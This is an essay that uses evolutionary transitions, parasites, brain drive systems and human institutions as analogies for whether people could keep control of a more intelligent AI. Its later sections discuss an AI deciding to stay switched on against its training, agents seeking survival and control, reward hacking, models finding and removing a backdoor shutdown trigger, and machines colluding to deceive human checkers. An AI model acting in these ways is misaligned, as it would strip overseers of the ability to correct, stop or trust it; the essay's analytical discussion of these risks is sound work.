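In their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry tried to explain how some lineages had become so complex. As *Early evolution without a tree of life* recounts, they listed eight transitions:

1. Replicating molecules came together inside compartments.
2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over work that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, had done before.
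4. Simple cells gave rise to eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus.
5. Some organisms began to reproduce sexually.
6. Single cells formed animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies.
8. Primate societies became human societies with language.

The list mixes two kinds of change. DNA gave organisms a new way to store information, and language gave people a new way to pass it on, but neither joined independent organisms into a larger one. The origin of animals did, because cells that had once lived alone became parts of a body. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, note that new individuals and new systems of inheritance often appear together, but not always. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, puts the two in separate columns in a revised list of seven transitions.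 He no longer counts sex as a separate transition and adds the origin of plastids, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight.

Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, would go further and drop the genetic code and language from the list. A category is useful when its members have enough in common for findings about some to apply to the rest, and he thinks only the changes that produced new individuals have that much in common. He also compared eight versions of the list, including his own, and found only three transitions in all of them: eukaryotic cells, multicellular bodies, and colonies in which most members do not breed.

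In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set two conditions for a new individual. Units that could once reproduce alone must now be able to do so only as parts of the larger unit, and they must have so little conflict among them that the larger unit acts like a single organism. Because biologists count a group as an individual only if its parts have lost their independence, that loss is part of the definition rather than a finding.

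West and colleagues also list many partnerships that stopped short of a merger. Slime mould cells gather into a single body under harsh conditions, but can otherwise live alone for many generations. Plants of the bean family can grow without the bacteria that supply their nitrogen. Long cooperation doesn't have to end in a merger, and counting only the eight transitions would lead us to overestimate how often it does. The conditions for a transition don't determine whether the parts steer the whole, so the evidence on that question is more informative.

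### Turchin's levels of control

Another theory puts control at the centre. The physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin, in *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, a chapter of a book from 1977, describes what he calls a metasystem transition. Several copies of a system join into a whole, and a new subsystem arises that controls them. Turchin thought that the main steps in evolution, from the first moving cells to human society, all followed this pattern. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, which he wrote with Cliff Joslyn, gives the sequence:

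| What comes under control | What results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | A cell swims by beating a whip-like tail |
| Movement | Simple reflex | The cell swims away from a harmful chemical |
| Simple reflex | Complex reflex | An animal reacts to food only when it is hungry |
| Complex reflex | Learning by association | A dog learns that a whistle means food |
| Association | Human thinking | A person deliberately links a face with a name |
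| Human thinking | Culture | Schools and customs shape what people think about |

Turchin also claimed that as the parts specialise, they lose abilities they needed to live independently, which other parts now supply. He thought the parts multiply too, mostly after the new level of control has begun to form, because large numbers of them only become useful to the whole at that point. If he was right, rapid growth in the number of parts can be a sign that something else has started to control them.

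Turchin also expected people to connect their nervous systems directly and form "human super-beings", according to a collection of his sayings. Under his theory, a new level would then control each person as one of its parts.

Turchin's theory includes systems that the biological one doesn't. He counts an army as a metasystem because it puts conscripts under a common command, but it isn't a new individual in biology because soldiers can leave and have children. He also counts a computer whose program controls its arithmetic, although nothing in it reproduces.

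The theory of major transitions has better support. It led biologists to compare many species, and they found that cells became permanently dependent on life in a body only in lineages where daughter cells stay together after division. This dependence has never evolved where unrelated cells gather from their surroundings, as they do in slime moulds.

Turchin's theory is harder to test. He counts something as a metasystem transition only if a new level of control appears, so a list of such transitions can't show that new levels always take control. He also uses "control" so loosely that a new level can control the old one without any separate part being in charge. Turchin and Joslyn accept that this was the case in the earliest bodies, where control amounted to holding the cells together.

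### From free-living bacterium to mitochondrion

About 1.8 to 2 billion years ago, a cell engulfed a bacterium and failed to digest it, according to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*. The bacterium had all the genes it needed to live alone. Free-living bacteria today usually have thousands of genes, but human mitochondria, which descend from the engulfed bacterium, have only 37. Thirteen of these encode proteins, and the other 24 help to build those proteins. *Mitochondrial Cytochrome bc1 Complex as Validated Drug Target* reports that a human mitochondrion contains up to 1,500 different proteins, so its own DNA may encode less than 1 per cent of them.

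Many bacterial genes disappeared early because the host already had genes that did the same job. Others moved to the nucleus, as Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston (2024), in *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes*, explain. A transfer can happen in four steps:

1. A piece of mitochondrial DNA enters the nucleus and becomes part of a chromosome.
2. Mutations allow the cell to read the new copy and send its protein back to the mitochondrion.
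3. Both copies work for a time.
4. A mutation ruins the mitochondrial copy, and the cell survives because it still has the one in the nucleus.

Genes in the nucleus suffer less damage than genes in mitochondria, and the cell doesn't have to maintain hundreds of copies of them. Genes are also more likely to move from mitochondria to the nucleus than the other way, because a cell can survive when one of its many mitochondria breaks open and spills its DNA, but it usually dies if its nucleus breaks open.

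Besides the mitochondrion's components, the nucleus gained control of when mitochondria divide and how they are shared between daughter cells. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei* lists this control among the steps that turned bacteria into parts of a cell. Host control may not take long to develop. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its photosynthetic partner far more recently than cells acquired mitochondria, and *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control* argues that the host gained control of whole chains of reactions in the partner when the partner lost a few central genes. A unit can therefore lose control while it still has most of its parts.

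Mitochondria may have kept some genes because some of the proteins they encode repel water and are hard to move through the membrane from outside. Genes kept on site may also let each mitochondrion respond quickly to its own energy needs, which the distant nucleus could do only slowly. Veeraragavan and colleagues found statistical support for both explanations. The remaining local control has proved durable. According to *The Effects of Rapid Mitochondrial Gene Loss on Organellar Proteomes*, most animals with two-sided bodies have kept the same 37 genes for more than 500 million years. But mitochondria keep this control only while the cell needs it. Some parasites that live without oxygen have lost all their mitochondrial DNA, and researchers have found one oxygen-avoiding organism with no trace of a mitochondrion.

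The host need not end up in control. Von der Dunk, Hogeweg and Snel (2024), in *Intracellular signaling in proto-eukaryotes evolves to alleviate regulatory conflicts of endosymbiosis*, simulated mergers between two simple cells, each with genes that timed its own division. The pair died if the host died or had no partner left inside it. Molecules leaked between the two cells and upset their timing. Of ten populations that started from the same genes, three died out. Of the other seven, two evolved host control of the partner's division, one evolved partner control of the host's, and in four each cell influenced the other's division. The most successful population had host control. Ten runs of a simplified model can't establish the odds for real cells, but they suggest that being the smaller partner inside the host didn't determine which cell gained control.

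Mitochondria still have great influence over the cell. Most human cells would die without the energy mitochondria supply, and mitochondria can trigger a cell's self-destruction by releasing certain proteins. But a mitochondrion can't live outside the cell, and it can't withhold energy to get more from the cell. The cell's dependence on mitochondria has preserved them for nearly two billion years without giving them control of the cell.

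### Cells that became bodies

Animals began when the daughters of a single cell stayed together after it divided. Bourke (2023) argues in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that these cells had no conflict of interest at first because they all carried the same genes. A cell that stopped reproducing lost nothing in evolutionary terms if its sister produced the next generation.

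The cells then divided the work. Muscle cells contract and nerve cells carry signals, and neither kind could now feed itself as a free-living cell. In many animals a small group of cells, the germ line, separates from the rest early in life and later produces the eggs or sperm. Every other cell lineage ends when the body dies. Plants have no such early separation and have kept more of the old flexibility, so a cutting from a stem can grow into a whole new plant.

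Conflict between cells returned as bodies grew, because every cell division can introduce mutations. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, and each division adds one cell, so building a body takes at least that many divisions. If only one division in a billion produced a cell that ignored the normal limits on growth, the body would contain 30,000 such cells.

Bodies have several defences against such cells. Checks inside each cell can halt its division, signals from neighbouring cells keep it in its place, and damaged cells often destroy themselves. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (Bertolaso and Dieli, 2017) reports that because of these defences, people develop cancer less than once in a lifetime on average, despite having trillions of cells that could start one.

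Cancer occurs when the defences fail. A line of cells multiplies at the expense of the body and usually dies with it. There are a few exceptions, including a cancer of dogs that has spread from animal to animal during mating for thousands of years, so its cells have long outlived the dog in which they arose. These cells still need another dog to live in, and nothing suggests that they can direct what the dog does beyond making it ill.

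Bertolaso and Dieli warn against treating cancer simply as a revolt by mutant cells. A single cancer-linked mutation often gives a cell no growth advantage, some stages of the disease have little to do with genetic change, and a cell's surroundings strongly affect what it becomes. They consider it plausible that some cancer cells could return to normal behaviour. On this view, a body restrains its cells partly by attacking those that turn cancerous and partly by providing conditions in which cells rarely do.

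### Workers that do not breed

In colonies of ants, termites and some bees and wasps, one or a few queens lay most of the eggs and the workers raise the young. Evolutionary biologists explain this with Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. An animal's genes spread better if it helps its parents to breed instead of breeding itself when

b × r(siblings) > c × r(offspring)

Here b is the number of extra siblings that survive because of the help, c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and r is relatedness, the extent to which two animals share genes through common descent. If the queen mates with only one male in her life, a worker is on average as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring, with r = 0.5 for both. A worker who could have raised four young then does better by staying if her help adds five siblings.

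The colony isn't free of conflict even so. Worker ants, bees and wasps can often lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Suppose the queen has mated with n males, each of whom fathered an equal share of the workers. A worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is then

0.125 + 0.25/n

A worker's relatedness to one of the queen's sons is 0.25. If the queen has mated once, other workers' sons are closer relatives, at 0.375. With two mates the two figures are equal, and with ten the workers' sons fall to 0.15. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, and workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. Bourke calls this worker policing, and it doesn't require orders from the queen. As a result, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

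Biologists disagree about how the workers lost their independence. According to Bourke, the biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues that it happened when workers began to grow up with bodies permanently suited to helping and unable to mate. By then, lifelong pairing had removed the conflict over whether to help. Bourke replies that a conflict remained over who would succeed the queen. A worker in a nest of ten has a fair chance of replacing the queen and so benefits from staying able to mate, but in a colony of 10,000 the chance is negligible. As colonies grew, workers may therefore have stopped benefiting from independence before they lost it.

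A colony's behaviour comes from many workers reacting to one another, and no single worker has much effect on it. The queen doesn't direct the colony, and in some species the workers even kill her. When honeybees need a new home, scouts inspect possible sites and dance to advertise them, and the swarm goes where enough scouts agree. Most bee species never formed colonies like these, and their females still breed alone.

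### Bands, kingdoms and nations

Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, applies Turchin's idea to human history. He finds three levels of social control, each relying on a new source of energy and a new way of handling information.

| Level | Size | Main energy source | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Typically 100 to 250 people | Hunting | Spoken language |
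| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | From 1,000 to as many as 100 million | Farming | Writing |
| Nation-states | Up to about 1.5 billion | Fossil fuels | Printing |

At each step the older groups became parts of the new one, often against their will. Very few bands still govern themselves, though their members' descendants are everywhere. But individuals did not lose influence every time. Last observes that nation-states are usually less centralised than the largest farming empires were and give their citizens more say.

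His scheme fits some of the history better than the rest. He counts the Inca Empire among the farming societies, but the Incas governed millions of people using knotted cords rather than writing in the usual sense. Three transitions are also too few to establish a law, and he chose them already knowing the outcome.

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, looked for signs that society is becoming a new individual, with people as its parts. He followed the largest political unit in the world over the past 12,000 years and compared it with growing bodies and insect colonies. His three criteria were size (the number of members), specialisation (roughly the number of different occupations) and inseparability, which means that a member or small group that leaves can't survive and reproduce in complete isolation from other societies.

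| Society | Approximate population | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer tribe | Hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| Uruk, an early city-state in Mesopotamia | 90,000, with the surrounding land | More than 10 |
| Ancient Egypt | 0.9 to 1.6 million | More than 60 |
| Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Largest modern states | More than 1 billion | Thousands |

The largest society grew about ten-million-fold, and the number of occupations grew with it. Carmel thinks people have been almost completely inseparable from society since the first cities, because no small group has all the skills it would need to live on its own. He concludes that human society may be undergoing a transition to a new individual, though at a very early stage, since states still collapse often.

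The most important difference from biology is in reproduction. In bodies and insect colonies, the first specialisation separates the members that reproduce from those that don't, and it appears in groups of only hundreds. Human societies of a billion people have no such division. Carmel suggests that culture can change a society without one, because people can learn new behaviour from anyone, while genes pass only from parent to child.

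His evidence is uneven. The population figures are rough but good enough to show growth on this scale. The claim about inseparability rests on reasoning, since almost no data exist on how often small groups once broke away. Carmel also accepts that each trend could have another cause. He proposes four further tests. If he is right, then as societies become more complex:

- they should regulate their members more
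- they should meet more of their members' basic needs
- they should win a growing share of disputes with individuals
- their populations should depend less on the climate

Some of these would be hard to interpret. A growing number of regulations might show that the state had more control over its citizens, or that citizens had made the state protect them from employers and polluters.

Others doubt that any such transition is under way. West and colleagues say humans fail both of their conditions, because people don't depend on one another as cells do, and they still have serious conflicts. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* similarly objects to the last item on the 1995 list, because language did not turn free-living people into parts of a larger individual. In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), Francis Heylighen and Donald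 Campbell use Turchin's own theory and still find human society only weakly integrated, because people who cooperate also keep competing.

Part of the dispute comes from using "dependence" to mean both needing some society and needing a particular one. Hardly anyone could survive without some society, as Carmel says, but people can often exchange one society for another, while a liver cell can't leave its body for a different one. About 300 million people now live outside the country where they were born. Being able to leave gives people some influence over governments that want to keep them, and they can also organise, vote and rebel. There is therefore strong evidence that people increasingly depend on society, but only weak evidence that they have become its cells.

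### A takeover by a new kind of gene

In all these cases the older units continued inside the larger system. The Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed a more drastic change, which he called genetic takeover. From the 1960s he argued that the first things to evolve were crystals of clay:

1. A clay crystal grows in layers, and each new layer copies irregularities in the one below.
2. When the crystal breaks, the pieces carry the pattern away and continue to grow.
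3. Patterns that help crystals to grow and spread become more common.
4. Some crystals do better because they help to form organic molecules, which, for example, hold the clay together.
5. Some of these molecules begin to copy themselves, and do it better than the clay.
6. Life continues with the organic molecules alone.

The clay's product would then have displaced it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec applied this idea to the future, arguing that a second takeover had begun, in which human culture and its machines would eventually carry on without DNA or the people it builds.

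The evidence for clay genes is poor, and nobody has found a clay that evolves. In 2007 the chemist Bart Kahr and colleagues tested the principle with crystals of another substance, which they split and used as seeds for new crystals. The new crystals inherited some of the old defects but also acquired so many fresh ones that they could not pass information on reliably. Any crystal gene would have to overcome this problem, though the result does not rule out clay.

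DNA's takeover from RNA has much better support. Szathmáry sees ample evidence that life once used RNA both to store genes and to speed up reactions. He adds that many researchers doubt RNA came first, because it is hard to explain how it could have formed, so there may have been an earlier replicator. DNA now stores the genes of every known cell, but RNA remains essential for making proteins, and a bacterium can contain several times as much RNA as DNA. So in the best-supported takeover, the old genetic material survived in a different role. Moravec's prediction that the makers will become unnecessary depends on the version of genetic takeover with the least evidence.

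### Survival, reproduction and steering

| Older unit | Did it survive? | Can it still reproduce independently? | Does it steer the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay genes (hypothetical) | None known | No | No |
| RNA genes | Yes, mostly in other roles | No; even viruses with RNA genes need cells | It helps to regulate cells, but DNA holds the lasting instructions |
| Bacteria that became mitochondria | Yes, in nearly all eukaryotes | No | It has influence, but the nucleus controls most of its functions |
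| Single cells in animals | Yes | No, apart from a few cancers that still need a host | No single cell does |
| Insects in colonies | Yes | Queens breed with workers' help; most workers breed rarely or never | Many workers do together, but none alone |
| Bands and tribes | A few still govern themselves | Rarely, as separate societies | Very little |
| Individual people in states | Yes | They can have children, but need some society | Partly, and very unequally |

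The older units usually survived, and often became far more abundant. About 20 quadrillion ants are alive today, nearly all of them workers that will leave no offspring. As Turchin's account of multiplying parts would lead one to expect, large numbers didn't bring control. So if humans were numerous and well fed in some later system, that would be little evidence that they controlled it.

Relatives that stayed outside the larger systems often did well too. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler forms of life continued to live alongside more complex ones. Bacteria from the same broad group as the ancestor of mitochondria are among the most common organisms in the sea, and they still reproduce on their own. Hunter-gatherers had less success staying outside because farming states wanted the same land.

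None of the older parts planned the biological changes, since bacteria and insects can't plan. Natural selection favoured each step for its immediate effects, whatever it led to later. Human history is only a partial exception. Kings planned conquests, but the people who settled in the first villages of the Levant, some 12,000 years ago, could not have foreseen the cities that appeared more than 6,000 years later. Once states existed, people could see what they had become part of and try to change it. In many countries they won votes and legal rights that the subjects of early kingdoms never had, and so regained at least some of the influence they had lost.

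## Has a less intelligent system ever kept control of a more intelligent one?

According to Fortune (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who warns about the dangers of AI, can cite only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother. Others have suggested that genes control brains, or that a simple part of the brain controls a cleverer part. Some parasites steer hosts far more complex than themselves, and people routinely rely on doctors and managers who know more than they do. Such a case would help with a successor intelligence only if it involved real control and people could copy the way it works.

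### Genes and the drives they build

Genes can't control a brain from moment to moment, because cells need minutes to make a new protein, while a driver can brake in about a second. Genes influence behaviour in advance, by building a nervous system with drives such as hunger and sexual desire. Animals with these drives left more descendants, even though they knew nothing about genes.

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins called living bodies survival machines for their genes. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich accepts this account of human origins but argues that people can stop acting as survival machines. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, survival posed problems too complex for fixed responses, so brains evolved a general analytic system alongside their automatic ones. The analytic system can recognise an impulse that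 works against the person's own interests, and sometimes override it.

Writers disagree about how far people can rebel against their genes. In *On Human Nature* (1978), the biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that genes hold culture on a very long leash, but that human values will always be constrained by their effects on the gene pool. Progress Focused's *Our rebellion against our genes* (2016) uses the same image to explain Dawkins and Stanovich, with most animals on a short leash and people able to resist. In a passage that Grunberg quotes in *Rebellion*, Dawkins says that our brains rebel against our genes "in a small way every time we use contraception".

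Genes, like cells, have no goals, so the closest they can come to keeping control is for people to keep behaving in ways that spread them. Much of the evidence supports Wilson. Most people who lose weight by dieting regain much of it within a few years, however well they understand why they want to eat. Contraception hasn't made people lose interest in sex, and most people still have children. In 2016, 86 per cent of American women aged 40 to 44 were mothers, and couples who cannot conceive often spend large sums on fertility treatment.

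But drives are a crude way to make people reproduce. People who use contraception keep the pleasure of sex but frustrate the purpose it served for their genes, as Prospect observes in its review of Stanovich's book. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* reports that the average number of children per woman has fallen from almost 5 in 1950 to 2.2. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that this year's figure is at most 2.19. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they think the world needs about 2.20 to keep its population stable. The United Nations puts the current rate slightly higher, at 2.23, and the economists accept that such a small gap could be a measurement error.

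The fall is much clearer in individual countries. Thailand had 0.87 births per woman in 2025. If that rate continued, each generation would be about 41 per cent as large as the one before, and there would be only 7 great-grandchildren for every 100 of today's adults. Governments have tried to reverse such declines with payments and other incentives, but Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) finds that once a country's rate drops to 1.5 or less, it stays low.

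Natural selection might eventually raise fertility again. Suppose that a tenth of women have three children each, the rest average 1.5, and children always copy their parents. After four generations, 64 per cent of people would belong to the group with large families, and the population would be growing. Real children copy their parents far less reliably, so a recovery could take many centuries, if it happened at all. Still, the example shows that genes affect behaviour in two ways. They build each generation's drives, and the genes of people who have more children become more common in the next generation.

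People could copy both methods by giving machines drives and by deciding which machines to run, copy or delete. They also have foresight, which natural selection lacks. But natural selection has had enough time to correct its failures, and no brain has ever been able to stop it. A successor intelligence might learn to resist people's selection long before they had finished improving its drives.

### Does evolution show what training will do to AI?

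In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares uses human evolution as a warning about AI. He argues that natural selection selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet produced people who don't care about doing so. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to, they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms, which let people have sex without passing on their genes.

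Soares expects an AI system to undergo a similar change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". Its abilities would suddenly extend far beyond the situations its developers trained it on, but its good behaviour would not. He thinks abilities spread easily because the same habits of accurate reasoning work in physics, biology and business, whereas nothing similar leads a machine to the goals its makers intended. In his example, developers train a system to let certain characters remove it from video games, and conclude that it will accept being switched off. Once the system understands the world well enough, it works out that it can achieve more by staying on, and the training fails.

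The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. He argues that human abilities rose suddenly because culture began to preserve some of what individuals learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost when they died. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while evolution adjusts the genes once. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so Pope sees no similar untapped source of sudden progress in AI.

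Pope also rejects the comparison between people using condoms and a machine turning against its training. He argues that each child's brain learns afresh from the rewards of the world it grows up in. Modern people therefore want different things from their ancestors on the African savannah because they were trained in different surroundings, not because they were trained on the savannah and then moved to a new world. To repeat evolution's mistake, he argues, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards didn't mention human aims, give it billions of times more computing than the process supervising it, and then leave it alone. He compares this to a carmaker fitting landmines as hubcaps, a mistake so unusual that other carmakers can learn nothing from the resulting explosions.

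Pope is more convincing on the speed of change, because a single case with a known and unusual cause is weak evidence that all learning systems improve in sudden jumps. He accepts that AI could still improve very fast if it took over AI research or gathered its own data, but he expects that people could test for problems as this happens. Since he wrote, agents have begun to do a good part of the research at OpenAI, so AI taking over AI research is no longer only a theoretical possibility.

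His point about values is less reassuring. If people want different things because they keep learning in a changing world, a machine that keeps learning after its release might change in the same way. It could also change the world it learns from, as people did when they invented ice cream and video games. The crucial difference would be that developers can watch a machine and retrain it, whereas nobody was watching to correct human drives when the first condoms appeared. We can't learn from the history of genes whether developers can do this fast enough, because that depends on the machines and their supervisors.

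### How a simple system trains a clever one

Elon Musk drew a more hopeful comparison from the human brain on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that the cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter than the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion and motivation, yet works mostly to keep that system happy. Phones and computers now help the cortex do this. Musk suggested that a benign AI might become another layer serving the same simple desires, with humans as its "source of will".

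Musk describes the limbic system as a primitive part of the brain that even reptiles have. Neuroscientists no longer think that evolution simply added a clever layer on top of an old one. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the ancestor of all vertebrates already had early versions of both kinds of system. They instead divide the brain by function, an idea they credit to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and cerebellum, acquires knowledge and skills during life. A "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reflexes and supplies the rewards that shape what the learning subsystem learns. Asterisk compares the cortex at the start of life to an untrained neural network.

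Under this theory, the steering subsystem doesn't have to understand the plans it rewards. When a baby tastes something sweet, innate circuits send a reward signal, and the learning subsystem becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to it. Thirty years later, the same person may take a bus across town to a particular bakery. The innate circuits have no concept of buses or bakeries, but they can still detect sugar when the person eats the cake.

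Maps of the mouse brain fit this account. Chen and Macosko report that the steering regions contain the greatest variety of neuron types, although they have far fewer neurons than the cortex or cerebellum. The learning regions consist mostly of the same few types repeated many times. We would expect this pattern if the steering system needed a special circuit for each innate drive and the learning system needed a lot of general capacity. Stimulation experiments also support this account. Researchers have made rodents thirsty or nauseous by stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions, and stimulating the same regions in human patients has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity.

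The maps come from several laboratories, but Chen and Macosko's interpretation of them is not an independent check on Byrnes, who discussed it with them at length and helped with the writing. It is also hard to find behaviour that would refute the interpretation, because if every motive counts as a product of the steering subsystem, that subsystem has complete control by definition. In 1981, for example, ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in a protest over their status, apparently overriding their hunger. Chen and Macosko count compassion and social bonding as innate drives too, so a supporter could say that loyalty to comrades had outweighed the need for food.

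People have also begun to alter their own drives. Doctors prescribe drugs that imitate the hormone GLP-1 for diabetes and obesity, and these drugs reduce appetite and seem to help with some addictions. Chen and Macosko note that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have receptors for the hormone. A patient who takes such a drug because she wants to eat less is using the more intelligent part of her brain to change the part that rewards it. A machine that could edit its own reward system might change its drives much more.

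Another weakness of Musk's proposal is that an AI system would not be tied to innate drives as the cortex is, unless engineers created such a tie. The cortex serves these drives because it has learned under their rewards since before birth and can't leave the body they share. If engineers did connect an AI system's rewards to human pleasure, it might learn to produce the pleasure without the things that people value. Sugary food and social media already exploit innate drives in this way. Chen and Macosko compare such cases to an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race in a computer game, but circled endlessly to collect bonus points. An AI system could therefore keep a person's limbic system fully satisfied even if that person had lost all control over their future.

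Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align partly because developers add a simple reward for good behaviour after most of the training, while brains have a rich system of competing drives from the start. The idea is worth testing, but nobody has shown that a richer set of drives would make a machine safer, and in humans the same system also produces addiction and a wish for status.

### Babies and their parents

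Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control as steps toward its other goals. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he therefore proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would protect people even after it could overpower them. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to Fortune. TechCentral.ie quotes him as preferring mothers to assistants because "you can't fire your mother". Its columnist calls the idea sexist, but the argument doesn't depend on mothers, since fathers and adoptive parents also respond to babies' needs.

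A baby has real influence over its parents, but only over a few things. It can get food, warmth and company at any hour by crying. It can't choose where the family lives or stop a doctor from vaccinating it. As it grows, its parents give it more say because they expect it to become their equal. People living under a much more capable machine might never become its equal.

The more basic objection is that evolution, not the baby, created the parents' motives, over millions of years in which parents who neglected their young tended to leave fewer descendants. The baby only triggers a response that already exists, and other animals can trigger it too. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick even after the chick has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest and grown several times larger than the warbler. A parental instinct in a machine could misfire in the same way if the machine's idea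 of what to protect didn't quite match human beings.

Natural selection keeps parents caring for their young because animals that neglect them usually leave fewer descendants. Competition among machines might have the opposite effect, with those that neglect people ending up with more copies. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two future nations run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One is devoted to satisfying its people's every wish, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second becomes more powerful and may take over the first.

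Hinton's proposal therefore describes an outcome more than a method. According to Entrepreneur, he said he didn't know how to build such instincts, but that researchers had to work on it. The comparison does show that a more capable mind can put a weaker one first for many years, even when this requires great sacrifice.

### Parasites that steer their hosts

Parasites can control much more intelligent animals without the animals' goodwill. Carpenter ants infected by *Ophiocordyceps* fungi leave the nest, climb a plant and clamp their jaws onto a leaf or twig. The ant dies there, and the fungus grows a stalk out of its head to spread spores. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* reproduces sexually only in cats. In 2000, Manuel Berdoy and colleagues found that infected rats lost their normal aversion to the smell of cats, which presumably makes them easier to catch. Rabies virus,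 which has only five genes, can make a dog aggressive just when the dog's saliva is full of virus.

These parasites don't have to match the variety of their host's behaviour. Each benefits from one or two changes in that behaviour at the right time, which the host carries out with its own muscles and senses. This is consistent with Ashby's law of requisite variety, as is an off switch. But no parasite can make an ant do whatever the parasite needs at any given time.

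Even this narrow control took a long time to evolve. A fossil leaf from Germany, about 48 million years old, has bite marks like those that infected ants make today. The control also depends on a close fit between the two species. In a 2014 experiment, one of the fungi could kill several kinds of ant but changed the behaviour only of those it normally infects. Many unsuccessful variants of each parasite must have died out, and people may not get many attempts with a successor intelligence.

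Engineers can already build something similar by training a model to behave differently whenever it reads a secret phrase. In principle, the phrase could make the model stop working. But a machine that was good at AI research might find the trigger and remove it, whereas an ant can't examine its own nervous system. Anyone who learned the phrase could also use it.

### Patients, shareholders and kings

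Human institutions are a better source of methods that people could copy, because people designed them. Economists call someone who delegates work a principal and the person who does it an agent. The agent often knows far more than the principal. A patient can rarely tell whether an operation is necessary, and most shareholders couldn't run the company they own.

Agents do take advantage of this. In a 2016 study, the economists Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi compared births in which the mother was a doctor with similar births in which she wasn't. The doctors were almost 10 per cent less likely to have a caesarean. Among the other mothers, the number of caesareans depended more on whether the hospital's doctors had a financial reason to perform them, which suggests that expert patients were harder to persuade.

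Patients who aren't doctors still have some protection. They can ask for a second opinion, sue, or go elsewhere, and medical boards can take away a doctor's licence. Company owners rely on auditors, courts and managers who want each other's jobs. These safeguards can fail for years. Managers at the energy company Enron hid its debts until it collapsed in 2001. Its shareholders had lost nearly everything by then, although several managers later went to prison.

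All these checks depend on other people who are about as able as the agent. A patient may know little medicine, but the expert witness in a malpractice trial knows as much as the defendant. If no person could understand a machine's work, people would have to use some machines to check others. That would help only if the machines made different mistakes. If three advisers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three are copies of one program with the same faults, the majority is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. Machines might also collude to deceive the people who consult them.

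Rulers have often lost power to officials who had no effective rivals. The Merovingian kings of the Franks left more and more of the government to their chief official, the mayor of the palace. In 751 one of these mayors, Pepin the Short, deposed the last Merovingian and became king. In Egypt the sultans relied on the mamluks, whom they bought as enslaved boys and trained as soldiers. The mamluks killed their sultan in 1250 and ruled the country for more than 250 years. Norbert Wiener supposed that clever slaves must often have got the better of their masters, and the mamluks come close to being an example. They were better at fighting, and nobody else in Egypt could stop them, but they weren't necessarily more intelligent than the sultans.

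### The gorillas' position

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell uses the name "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep control of more intelligent machines. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas began to split from the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans. Humans became much more capable than gorillas, which now survive only where people leave them enough forest.

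Gorillas had none of the means of control found in the other cases. Their ancestors didn't give humans their drives, and humans never needed anything that gorillas could withhold. Gorillas also couldn't call on other animals as clever as people to keep people in check. The comparison therefore illustrates well what can happen to a species with no method of control. It can't show that every method would fail, because people can at least choose whether and how to build a successor.

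The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa rose from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016, thanks to patrols, veterinary care and money from tourists. The gorillas had no part in the decision to protect them, and people could reverse it. An article in Scientific American expresses the hope that machines might similarly leave the Earth to humans and mine the outer planets, since they don't need oxygen or organic food. People would then survive for as long as the machines had no use for the Earth.

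### Which ways of keeping control have precedents?

A less intelligent party might keep control of a more intelligent one through greater power, the other's dependence on it, the other's motives, or by raising its own abilities to match.

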